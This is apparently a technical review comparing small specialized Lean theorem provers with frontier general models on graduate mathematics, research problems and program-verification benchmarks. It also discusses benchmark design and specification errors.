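Some small provers also seem unable to use new information they are given. *LAMP* (2026) tested systems on 90 problems that depend on an ontology, a formal vocabulary for a particular subject, and gave every system the relevant definitions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved eight problems, a 7B Kimina prover three, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B one. The general model that LAMP normally uses solved 58.9% without an agent loop and 96.7% with it. Inside the loop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 88.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 68.9%. The specialized provers never ran inside the loop, so the test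 can't show whether feedback would have improved their results. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark of software proofs, has a similar limitation because it runs general models in a repair loop but runs Goedel-Prover-V2 and Aristotle with their own built-in feedback.

Long contexts are another obstacle, and a hundred examples may not be enough to overcome it. On the problems that Gemini 3 Flash solved only in h1, it made an average of 275 calls and read 23 million tokens, or roughly 80,000 per call. Pythagoras's developers fine-tuned their provers on examples of at most 8,192 tokens, and Chung and colleagues capped their tool examples at 16,384. A small prover in a loop like h1 would need either training on much longer sessions or a scaffold that gives it much less to read at a time.

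## Graduate and research mathematics

Most of the tests so far used competition problems, which resemble the problems that small provers train on. Graduate algebra, applied mathematics and unfinished research projects resemble that training data much less. Specialized provers that write whole proofs usually do badly on this material. General models without tools often do badly too, so comparisons need to account for which systems had tools.

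### Algebra and category theory

In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) assembled three sets of algebra problems in Lean. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours exams or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. To measure the difficulty, they gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra two and a half hours to solve five problems each, stated in ordinary language. The participants got 73% right on FATE-H and 21% on FATE-X.

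*LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) formalized 100 problems in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Proofs in this subject depend less on calculation or clever tricks than on finding the right general definitions in Mathlib and combining them.

| System | Parameters | Budget per problem | FATE-H | FATE-X | LeanCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671B | 64 attempts (LeanCat: 32), no tools | 3% | 0% | 9% |
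| Kimina-Prover | 72B | 64 attempts (LeanCat: 32), no tools | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32B | 64 attempts (LeanCat: 32), no tools | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | Undisclosed | One run of up to 50 rounds, with Lean feedback and search | 66% | 24% | 59% |

The last row comes from Requena and colleagues, who put the average cost at $12.60 per problem across these sets and PutnamBench. That row is the only one with tools, so the table can't show that general training beats specialized training. Without tools, no general model beat DeepSeek's prover on FATE-H. OpenAI's o3 solved 3% with 64 attempts, the same as DeepSeek's prover, and the other four general models solved nothing. On the easier FATE-M, DeepSeek's prover solved 62.7% and o3 solved 51.3%.

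LeanCat gives a better idea of what the tools contribute, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, was tested on it with three levels of help. It solved 12% of the problems with four independent attempts. It solved 21% in LeanBridge, an agent by Xu and colleagues that allows four rounds of search and correction, and 59% in AxProverBase, which allowed 50 rounds. The two scaffolds differ in more than the number of rounds.

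Xu and colleagues also separated feedback from search, using Gemini 3 Pro. It solved 8% with four independent attempts, 12% with four rounds of feedback from Lean, and 20% when it could search Mathlib as well. Without search it solved none of the 40 hardest problems, and with search it solved one. (The difficulty labels depend partly on which problems LeanBridge solved with five general models, including this one, so low scores in the hardest group are partly built in.)

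Specialized provers can succeed on graduate algebra. Seed-Prover 1.5, a specialist that works with tools, solved 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X, more than AxProverBase did. It used the same large budget as on PutnamBench. Writing a whole proof without checking anything along the way failed, as it did on PutnamBench. Neither study tested a prover with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

### Gaps in real Lean projects

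Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller prover in *SorryDB*. They collected proof gaps marked with `sorry` in 78 public Lean projects. Their test set contains 1,000 gaps that were recent as of January 2026. More than half come from projects that formalize particular theorems or theories, and the rest come from teaching materials, libraries, tools and benchmarks. Many had no published Lean proof, which makes contamination less likely than with contest problems.

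| Model | Gaps filled with 32 attempts, no tools |
|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 8.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% |

This is one of the fairer comparisons available, since every model had the same number of attempts and none had tools. The leading closed models were ahead, though GPT-5.2 led Goedel-Prover-V2-32B by only two points. The 8B prover's result is more discouraging, given that a fixed list of Lean's automatic tactics filled 8.4% of the gaps without a language model.

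Feedback again made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash filled 27.9% with up to 16 rounds of correction, and 30.3% when it could also search Mathlib. Letson and colleagues did not run the specialized provers with this feedback.

One gap came from a project on Brownian motion, the random path of a particle in a fluid. The task was to show that if a function is continuous from the right and has limits from the left, then its squared norm has both properties too. Goedel-Prover-V2 sketched the argument and left a `sorry` at each step. Gemini with search relied on a Mathlib theorem that doesn't exist. Gemini without search split the property into the two parts of the project's definition and proved each one directly.

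The highest possible score is unknown, because some of the statements may be false. All the methods together filled 35.7% of the gaps.

### Applied mathematics and a contrary result

AMBER, a benchmark of 200 applied mathematics problems from February 2026, asks for more than a proof. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, noticed that a model can often prove that a solution exists without finding it. A general theorem may guarantee that a function has a minimum, for example, without giving any clue to where it is. Many AMBER problems therefore have two gaps. To minimize

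½xᵀAx − bᵀx

for a symmetric positive-definite matrix A, the model must first define the solution, x = A⁻¹b, and then prove that it is the minimum.

With 16 attempts and no tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 12 problems and GPT-5.1 solved nine. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and the 72-billion-parameter Kimina prover solved eight each. No model solved any of the 100 problems in the hard half.

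Yang and colleagues conclude that general models consistently outperform specialized provers, but a difference of one to four problems in 200 is too small to support this. Nearly all of the difference comes from convex analysis, where the general models solved three to five problems and the specialized provers solved one or two. Every model solved exactly one problem in probability.

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues wrote 298 Lean statements for *MathAdv* (August 2026), at undergraduate and graduate level, in fields from number theory to functional analysis. On these statements, however, the specialized prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had the highest overall score, 21.9%, while GPT-5.4 without tools scored 10.6%.

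However, Yuan and colleagues describe Goedel-Prover-V2 and the second-placed system as using Lean-guided search, which GPT-5.4 did not have. A closer comparison for GPT-5.4 is DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter prover that scored 11.3% when it wrote whole proofs without search. The two scored about the same, even though the small prover came out in 2024.

Tools helped GPT-5.4 here, but they probably did not put it ahead. Running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it proved 21 problems that it had failed to prove alone. The published percentages correspond to a total of 320 problems, so GPT-5.4 solved 34 alone and at most 55 in Codex, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 70. (That total is larger than the number of Lean statements, so the percentages are probably all a little low.) MathAdv is therefore a real exception to the pattern in the other benchmarks, and a reason not to treat general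 models as better in every area of advanced mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 was strongest in number theory and linear algebra, which are closer to competition mathematics, and no system solved any topology problems.

### Testing the explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why specialized provers struggle outside competition mathematics. The definitions may be unfamiliar, the provers may have learned an outdated version of Mathlib, or training on Lean may have damaged more general skills. Letson and colleagues add that filling a gap inside a proof differs from proving a whole theorem. They did not test these possibilities, but other studies have tested some of them.

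The most direct test, *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), varies the definitions used in its exercises. It takes 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*. The companion builds numbers, sequences and limits from scratch instead of taking them from Mathlib. Each exercise comes with the definitions it needs and has a second version that uses Mathlib's definitions. GPT-5.1 drafted the second versions, and experts corrected 33 of them.

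| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |

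Every model did worse with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's. Two specialized provers of 7 and 8 billion parameters, given 16 times as many attempts as the general models, beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro with Mathlib's definitions but fell behind all three general models with Tao's.

The specialized provers did much worse on Tao's version of an exercise when it needed many new definitions. On the 35 exercises that needed none, they averaged about 67% in Tao's version and 68% in Mathlib's. On the 34 that needed at least ten, they averaged 6% in Tao's version and 53% in Mathlib's. The Mathlib versions of those 34 were only moderately harder than the rest, so the difficulty of the mathematics explains little of the drop in Tao's version.

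Unfamiliarity may not fully explain the gap either, because Tao's versions also require more work. One exercise is to prove that if P(m + 1) always implies P(m), and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. Mathlib has many theorems about order and addition, and tactics that apply them automatically. In Tao's version the natural numbers are a new type, and m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, so the prover has to prove basic facts about order and addition before it can use them.

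The general models had to do the same extra work. Since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only about half as many points as the 7B and 8B provers, specialized training probably accounts for some of the difference. But DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nearly as many points as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, so the size of the drop doesn't clearly separate general models from specialized provers.

Model size seems to help especially with new definitions. The 32B Goedel model beat the 8B one by 12 points on Tao's versions but by only two on Mathlib's. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is a worrying sign for proposals that rely on very small provers, since a proof about new software also has to use definitions the prover has never seen.

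There is less evidence about changes in Mathlib. On FATE-H, the general model DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct informal proof of 71% of the problems in one attempt, but wrote no valid Lean proof in 64 attempts at each. Jiang and colleagues examined attempts in which the informal proof was right and the Lean was wrong. In 70 of R1's 71 attempts, and 35 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 39, the model had misused something from Mathlib or invented something that isn't in it. These errors could come from an outdated memory of the library or from guessing, and the counts don't show which.

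The import errors that Gemini 3 Flash made in AxProverBase, but not in h1, are clearer evidence for general models. The obvious test would be to run a specialized prover on both the version of Mathlib it learned and a newer one, but no study here does this.

Training DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on proofs seems to have damaged some of its general abilities and improved others. Yuan and colleagues tested the model before and after this training. Its Lean score rose from 1.3% to 11.3%, and its score on questions that ask for an answer instead of a proof rose from 26% to 37%. Its score on multiple-choice questions about which theorem or method to use fell from 53% to 34%.

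Yuan and colleagues also gave four models a hint naming the most useful theorem or method. The hints helped two general DeepSeek models but substantially lowered the scores of two early Goedel provers. This fits the view that specialized provers have trouble using advice in ordinary language, though Goedel-Prover-V2 was not tested. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on AMBER to the loss of a more basic skill, following instructions, because the specialized provers often skipped the definition they were supposed to write. That explanation is plausible, especially since Goedel-Prover-V2 stopped using tools after fine-tuning, but the gap may be due to chance.

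### ProofBench in October 2026

Most of the general models in these studies are now about a year old, and current ones are much better. The clearest evidence is Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), whose private problems come from advanced undergraduate and graduate sources. Models get 40 turns, during which they can search Mathlib and run Lean but can't use the internet.

As of 29 October, four systems had solved all 100 problems: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Logical Intelligence's Aleph. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had each solved 99. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which LEAP used, had solved 26. The strongest models can now solve problems of this kind without an elaborate scaffold.

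The cheaper models have improved too. Claude Haiku 5.5, the lightest of Anthropic's current models on the list, solved 89, so graduate-level proving no longer requires the most capable model available. Anthropic does not publish the model's size, so the result is little evidence about how many parameters this takes.

The table has no entry for Goedel-Prover, Kimina-Prover or DeepSeek-Prover. The smallest model with a size in its name is Qwen 3.8 27B, a general model, which solved 16. Low scores on ProofBench can be misleading because a proof counts only if the model submits it. DeepSeek V4 also scored 16, but Vals AI found that nearly all the proofs it submitted were correct and that it usually ran out of turns before submitting one. A small prover with no training in tool use might fail for the same reason, even if it is good at mathematics.

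Like PutnamBench, ProofBench can no longer rank the leading systems. A newer leaderboard from Lean is meant to feature problems that public frontier models mostly could not solve when it opened. Its organizer usually dropped a problem if Harmonic's Aristotle could solve it in a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage there.

### Results in research mathematics

Nearly all the problems in these benchmarks have known solutions. AI systems have also settled open problems, some with Lean proofs. In May 2026, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, meaning that it produced a Lean proof of either the statement or its negation. This 2.5% success rate is unusually informative for a research result because the developers reported how many problems they had tried, but it applies only to that system and those problems.

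OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, all based on work by an unreleased frontier model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The accompanying post gives no success rate, but the public repository includes statistics on how many problems OpenAI attempted.

Xena gives the share of papers with Lean code as around 45% in one place and 40% (290 papers) in another. In about 38 of those papers, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a formal proof would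 have caught.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude. The Lean proof was 17 million lines long. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

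A second version, posted on 25 November, has only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that version too. The first Lean proof of a theorem can therefore be much longer than necessary. Even the short version is far too long for a small prover to write in one attempt, though some of its lemmas may be short enough.

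Anthropic has also used AI to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved. The Lean proof was 13 million lines long when the Xena post's author tried to compile it. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Formalizing a known argument is a different task from finding a new one, and it is closer to much of the work in verifying software, where programmers often know why their program is correct.

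These cases show that AI systems can produce formal proofs of major theorems. They don't show how often attempts succeed, because developers mostly announce successes, and they don't separate the model's contribution from the human's. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

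Large models' successes on famous problems also do not show that the work needed a frontier model. The companies that attempt these problems own the largest models and have no reason to use small ones, so their successes would probably come from large models even if a smaller model could have done some of the work.

No prover with fewer than 10 billion parameters appears to have settled an open research problem by itself in published work. AlphaProof, which is under that size, comes closest for its part in the Erdős results, but it worked from another agent's sketches, and LEAP later managed without AlphaProof. Running a small prover on all 353 problems, with and without a larger model's sketches, would show more about whether scale is needed than proving another famous theorem would.

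## Proving textbook programs correct in Lean

The tests so far have hardly covered proofs about programs. The simplest tests of program proving use exercises and algorithms from programming courses. Goedel-Code-Prover-8B did unusually well on these in March 2026, but agents built on frontier models have since done better.

### The form of a program proof

A program's specification has two parts. The precondition P describes the inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition Q describes what must be true of its output. To prove a program C correct is to prove that

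for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

Computer scientists abbreviate this to {P} C {Q}.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of a function that removes the element at position k from an array s. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

```lean
def remove (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Array Int :=
  s.eraseIdx! k

theorem remove_correct (s : Array Int) (k : Nat)
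    (hP : k < s.size) :
    (remove s k).size = s.size - 1 ∧
    (∀ i, i < k → (remove s k)[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
    (∀ i, k ≤ i → i < s.size - 1 →
      (remove s k)[i]! = s[i + 1]!) := by
  sorry
```

The precondition, `hP`, requires position k to exist. The postcondition has three clauses: the output is one element shorter, everything before position k is unchanged, and everything after it moves one place to the left. Lean counts positions from 0, so for s = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the only acceptable output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The first clause rules out [1, 2, 4], the second rules out [2, 2, 4, 5], and the third rules out [1, 2, 4, 4]. A software test would check a few such inputs, but the theorem covers every array and every valid k.

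One way proofs like this differ from competition mathematics is that each task can include its own definitions. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that takes a list in which one number appears once and all the others twice, and returns the number that appears once. The program's postcondition uses `filterlist`, a helper function that collects the copies of a given number. The helper exists only in this task, so no library has theorems about it.

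Goedel-Code-Prover therefore began by proving that the length of `filterlist`'s output equals the result of Lean's own counting function, so that it could then use the library's theorems about counting. It proved this first lemma by induction on the list, showing that the claim holds for the empty list and that, if it holds for some list, it still holds after one more element is added. The whole proof took six lemmas and more than 130 lines, although most programmers would consider the program obviously correct.

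Competition proofs rely heavily on tactics for algebra and inequalities, while program proofs need induction, case analysis and reasoning about lists or machine integers. This difference and the shortage of informal program proofs to learn from suggest that small provers would struggle with program proofs, as they did with Terence Tao's unfamiliar definitions.

### Three sets of tasks

VERINA has 189 tasks, each with a program, a specification and tests. The median program is nine lines long. Ye and colleagues tested programming and proving separately. In 2025, with one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote a correct program for 72.6% of the tasks but a valid proof for only 4.9%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which is specialized for mathematics, proved 11.2%, and the best result with up to 64 rounds of correction was 20.1%.

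Ye and colleagues also found that using Lean's error messages to correct a proof worked better than making the same number of separate attempts, for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and the 7B DeepSeek prover as well as the general models. This finding is better evidence than the LEAP study's uneven comparison, in which feedback did not help Goedel-Prover-V2.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 problems from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises. From an English description, a system must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. With ten minutes per problem, the best systems completed all of these steps for one of the 161 problems.

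*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlgoVeri, which has 77 classical algorithms and data structures. These are harder because their correctness often depends on a property of a whole data structure. For example, it is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement of a red-black tree (a kind of search tree) keeps the nearby elements in order, but proving insertion correct requires showing that the entire tree stays balanced.

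AlgoVeri poses the same tasks in Lean and in two other languages, Dafny and Verus, where the programmer supplies hints and an automatic solver does much of the proving. This makes proofs easier to write, but users must trust the solver, which is far larger than Lean's kernel and has a history of bugs. Gemini 3 Flash completed 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

### Goedel-Code-Prover's score for a plan

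Goedel-Code-Prover splits a goal into lemmas and then proves them. The score that rewards good splits in training also guides the search, so the search can drop a bad split before trying to prove its lemmas.

The score depends on d, the number of logical and program operators in a statement. If a goal G is split into lemmas with counts d₁ to d_k, their combined size is

D = T × log(exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(d_k/T))

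where log is the natural logarithm and T is a constant. D is slightly larger than the biggest of the counts. The score is then

S = v × max(1 − D/d(G), 0)

Here v is 1 if Lean confirms that the lemmas imply the goal and a tool called quickcheck finds no counterexample to any lemma in up to 1,000 random trials. Otherwise v is 0.

In the example with `filterlist`, the goal has 18 operators. One possible split has two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operators. If T is 1, then D = log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31, and if both checks succeed,

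S = 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54.

A lemma that restated the goal would make D at least 18 and the score 0. Extra lemmas lower the score only slightly as long as each is small. Sixteen lemmas with 8 operators each would still give a score of about 0.40.

Counting operators is a crude measure of difficulty, but it seems to work for programs. On VERINA, an unnormalized version of the score rated the proved task as easier in about 90% of random pairs of one proved and one unproved task. That version measures the size of what remains to be proved, so some of its success may reflect that small tasks are easier.

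Li and colleagues also applied the measure to theorems that people had split into lemmas. By this measure, the human split simplified 9 of 14 program-correctness theorems, but none of 10 theorems in pure mathematics. The measure is therefore unlikely to help with pure mathematics, and it would also reject some sensible ways to split program-correctness theorems.

### The search and its results

The first stage of the search tries up to 128 times to split a goal into lemmas, always choosing the open goal with the most operators. Lean rejects about half of the splits because the lemmas don't imply the goal. This stage ends early if another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open. In the second stage, the model writes a proof of each lemma and revises it in response to Lean's errors, for up to 128 rounds. For the main results, the search can run up to 32 times per task, with a 30-minute limit.

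Li and colleagues tested only the proving step, so the results below are not comparable with the earlier scores for systems that also had to write the program or specification. VERINA supplies its own programs. GPT-5.2 wrote the programs for CLEVER and AlgoVeri, which don't supply them, and the researchers checked these by hand.

| System | Budget | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
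| Best of five general models | 128 separate attempts | 19.6% | 23.6% | 18.2% |
| Best of four specialized provers | 128 separate attempts | 24.3% | 25.5% | 23.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | 32 runs of the search | 68.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% |

The specialized provers, which have between 32 billion and 671 billion parameters, did slightly better than the general models even though they had trained mainly on mathematics. Goedel-Code-Prover proved more than twice as many tasks as any of these models. Its proofs averaged 154 lines and 14 lemmas, and the longest was 680 lines.

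Li and colleagues stress that they did not match computation across the models and that the gap should not be credited to the model alone. A Goedel-Code-Prover run that reached every limit would call the model 128 + 32 × 128 = 4,224 times, and 32 such runs would make about 135,000 calls, compared with 128 for each of the other models. The time limit probably keeps real runs well below this. With a single run, Goedel-Code-Prover proved 29.1% of VERINA, only slightly more than the best specialized prover with 128 attempts.

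Li and colleagues gave two of the specialized provers up to 1,024 attempts, but the provers' scores levelled off well before that, so more attempts alone would not have closed the gap.

A better test of the model itself is to put other models into the same search. Li and colleagues did this on VERINA.

| Model that splits the goal | Model that proves the lemmas | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
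| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | 68.8% |

The search raised the score by 35 points with models that had no special training for it. Replacing both models with the trained 8B model added another 14 points. The search also raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open general model, from 20.1% to 44.9%.

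This is close to a direct comparison of a small specialist and a frontier model in the same agent loop, which the experiments on competition problems lacked. The small specialist won. The search suited it because it had trained on the same prompts and score, and stronger general models have appeared since. But the result shows that, on a narrow kind of task, a small model that has learned from much larger models' examples can plan and prove at least as well as they do.

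### Fifteen rounds of repair

A frontier model might still be better at repairing its own failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving models up to 15 rounds to repair a failed program and proof. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate nearly tripled in Dafny and also kept rising in Verus. GPT-OSS-120B improved for about three rounds and then stalled. With the total number of outputs fixed, long chains of repair gave GPT-OSS-120B no clear advantage over separate attempts, and often did worse.

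The gap between the two models nearly disappeared in Lean. With 15 rounds, Gemini completed 7.8% of the tasks and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 7.0%. Gemini's Lean attempts often cited theorems that don't exist or misused real ones. The study's evidence that frontier models are better at repair therefore comes mainly from Dafny and Verus.

It also provides little evidence about small specialists, because GPT-OSS-120B is a general model. Goedel-Code-Prover proved more tasks when it was allowed more rounds of revision, so a small model need not stall early.

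These scores exclude solutions that Lean accepted but a second language model rejected, for example because they used a simpler algorithm than the task requested. This check lowered GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean score from 23.4% to 11.7%. A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the program is the one the user wanted. For instance, any program that sorts, however slowly, meets a sorting specification.

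### Proved and resolved

In some benchmark tasks, the program does not meet its specification, so a system can resolve the task only by proving the negation of the statement. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, reported that Harmonic's system proved 160 of the 189 statements (84.7%) and disproved 23. The 96.8% in the title includes both the proved and disproved statements.

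Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* includes one of the refutations. Aristotle begins a proof, finds a mistake in the task, and shows that the statement fails for the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] and k = 2. The last step uses `native_decide`, the tactic that relies on compiled code. Li and colleagues would not have accepted this tactic in a proof.

Goedel-Code-Prover also disproved some tasks after quickcheck found counterexamples. EasyProver, the agent built on Claude Fable 5, ran once per task. For these benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues report only the number of tasks resolved.

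| Date | System | Measure | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | Aristotle | Proved | 160 of 189 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dec 2025 | Aristotle | Resolved | 183 of 189 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mar 2026 | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | Proved | 130 of 189 | 87 of 161 | 48 of 77 |
| Mar 2026 | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | Resolved | 153 of 189 | 97 of 161 | 62 of 77 |
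| Oct 2026 | EasyProver | Resolved | 189 of 189 | 113 of 143 | 77 of 77 |

EasyProver's 100% on VERINA is not directly comparable with Goedel-Code-Prover's 68.8%, because only EasyProver's figure includes refutations. With refutations included, Goedel-Code-Prover resolves 81%, and its shortfall on AlgoVeri drops from 29 tasks to 15.

EasyProver is still clearly ahead on VERINA and AlgoVeri. The CLEVER figures are harder to compare because EasyProver's results exclude 18 tasks that would not convert to its version of Lean. CLEVER and AlgoVeri also supply no programs, so the two systems may have been tested on different ones. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5 without their scaffold, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the model.

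### Half of CLEVER was wrong

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on every task in CLEVER and had them report any they considered impossible. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

Most of the errors, 48 of the 80, came from writing Lean incorrectly. A common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". A specification meant to describe what happens for valid inputs then requires every input to be valid, which no program can guarantee. Four tasks had other defects that made them infeasible. Two of these depended on unproved conjectures, including the Collatz conjecture. One of the four also had a faulty specification, so 78 sound tasks remained.

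The audit changes the scores a great deal. The table shows how often each agent wrote a program and proved that it met the reference specification, with one attempt per task.

| Model | All 161 tasks | 78 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 105 (65%) | 72 (92%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 (65%) | 70 (90%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 (48%) | 53 (68%) |

On CLEVER's full test, which also requires a specification equivalent to the reference, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 tasks. In 2025, the best systems had completed one task, though with weaker models and much less time. Kimi K2.5, the only one of the three models with open weights, did worse than the other two even though it had four hours per task and they had one hour.

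VERINA has fewer errors. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues had agents prove its existing programs correct, and the agents found 6 faulty tasks, leaving 183. Numina-Lean-Agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, proved 159 of these, Claude Code 136 and Aristotle 132. With a single attempt and no feedback, Kimina-Prover-72B proved 34, one more than Lean's automatic tactic `grind`. The agents had three attempts and could run Lean throughout, so their lead over Kimina-Prover overstates the difference between the models.

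Aristotle's 23 refutations suggest that this experiment missed some errors, unless Harmonic used a different version of VERINA. If 23 of the 189 statements were false, no system could have proved more than 166, and Goedel-Code-Prover's 130 proofs would cover at least 78% of the provable statements.

The same correction isn't possible for Goedel-Code-Prover's 54.0% on CLEVER. A faulty specification can make a task either impossible or easier, and Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 defective specifications. Some of Goedel-Code-Prover's 87 proofs were probably also for defective specifications, and Li and colleagues don't report a separate score for the 78 sound tasks.

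## Proving real code correct

Most of the programs in the last section are short functions written in Lean. Software in wider use is written in languages such as C and Rust, where numbers have a fixed size, variables change as the program runs, and one function may depend on many others. Agents built on frontier models can now prove a lot of this code correct. Small models have done best in languages where an automatic solver does part of the proof.

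### What real code adds

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give a simplified Rust function from ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers:

```rust
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let quotient = (*x * R) >> 32;
    *x = *x - quotient * Q;
}
```

The function replaces x with its remainder after division by Q, without dividing. Q is 3,329, and R is 2³²/Q rounded up, or 1,290,168. The shift `>> 32` divides by 2³² and drops the fraction. If x is 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671.

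In ordinary arithmetic, the only question is whether the formula gives the right remainder. But x is a 64-bit machine integer, so a multiplication can overflow and the subtraction can fall below zero. A tool called Aeneas makes these risks explicit when it translates the function into Lean:

```lean
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let y ← x * R
  let quotient ← y >>> 32#i32
  let z ← quotient * Q
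  x - z
```

Every operation here can fail, and a failure ends the whole computation. To prove that `reduce` returns the right remainder whenever x is less than 2Q, a prover must also show that no step fails. The Rust function changes x in place, while the Lean version returns a new value. The translation is still faithful because Rust's ownership rules prevent other code from accessing x in the meantime.

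A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, one invariant is that the total after i passes is i(i + 1)/2. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hardest part of the proof.

Real programs also come with much more context. Verification tasks from real Rust systems average 947 lines, compared with 32 for a set of small algorithms, according to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026).

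### Six hundred verification conditions

Many verification tools turn a program and its specification into logical formulas called verification conditions. If all the formulas are true, the program meets its specification. Automatic provers prove most of them, and people add hints to the code when the provers fail. One linked-list library in C needed about 600 lines of hints, nearly as many as there were lines of code.

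*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces NTP4VC, a benchmark of 600 verification conditions. Half come from C projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, the Contiki operating system and a drone autopilot. The rest come from algorithms and puzzles known to be hard to verify. To make the conditions harder to prove, the researchers deleted many of the human hints, then chose a set in which a strong group of automatic provers could prove only 22%.

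With eight attempts in Lean and no feedback, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 2.17% of the conditions and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B proved 3.00%, slightly more than the general models, which proved between 0 and 1.67%. However, the better specialized prover has 671 billion parameters, and the Lean test included no specialized prover with fewer than 32 billion.

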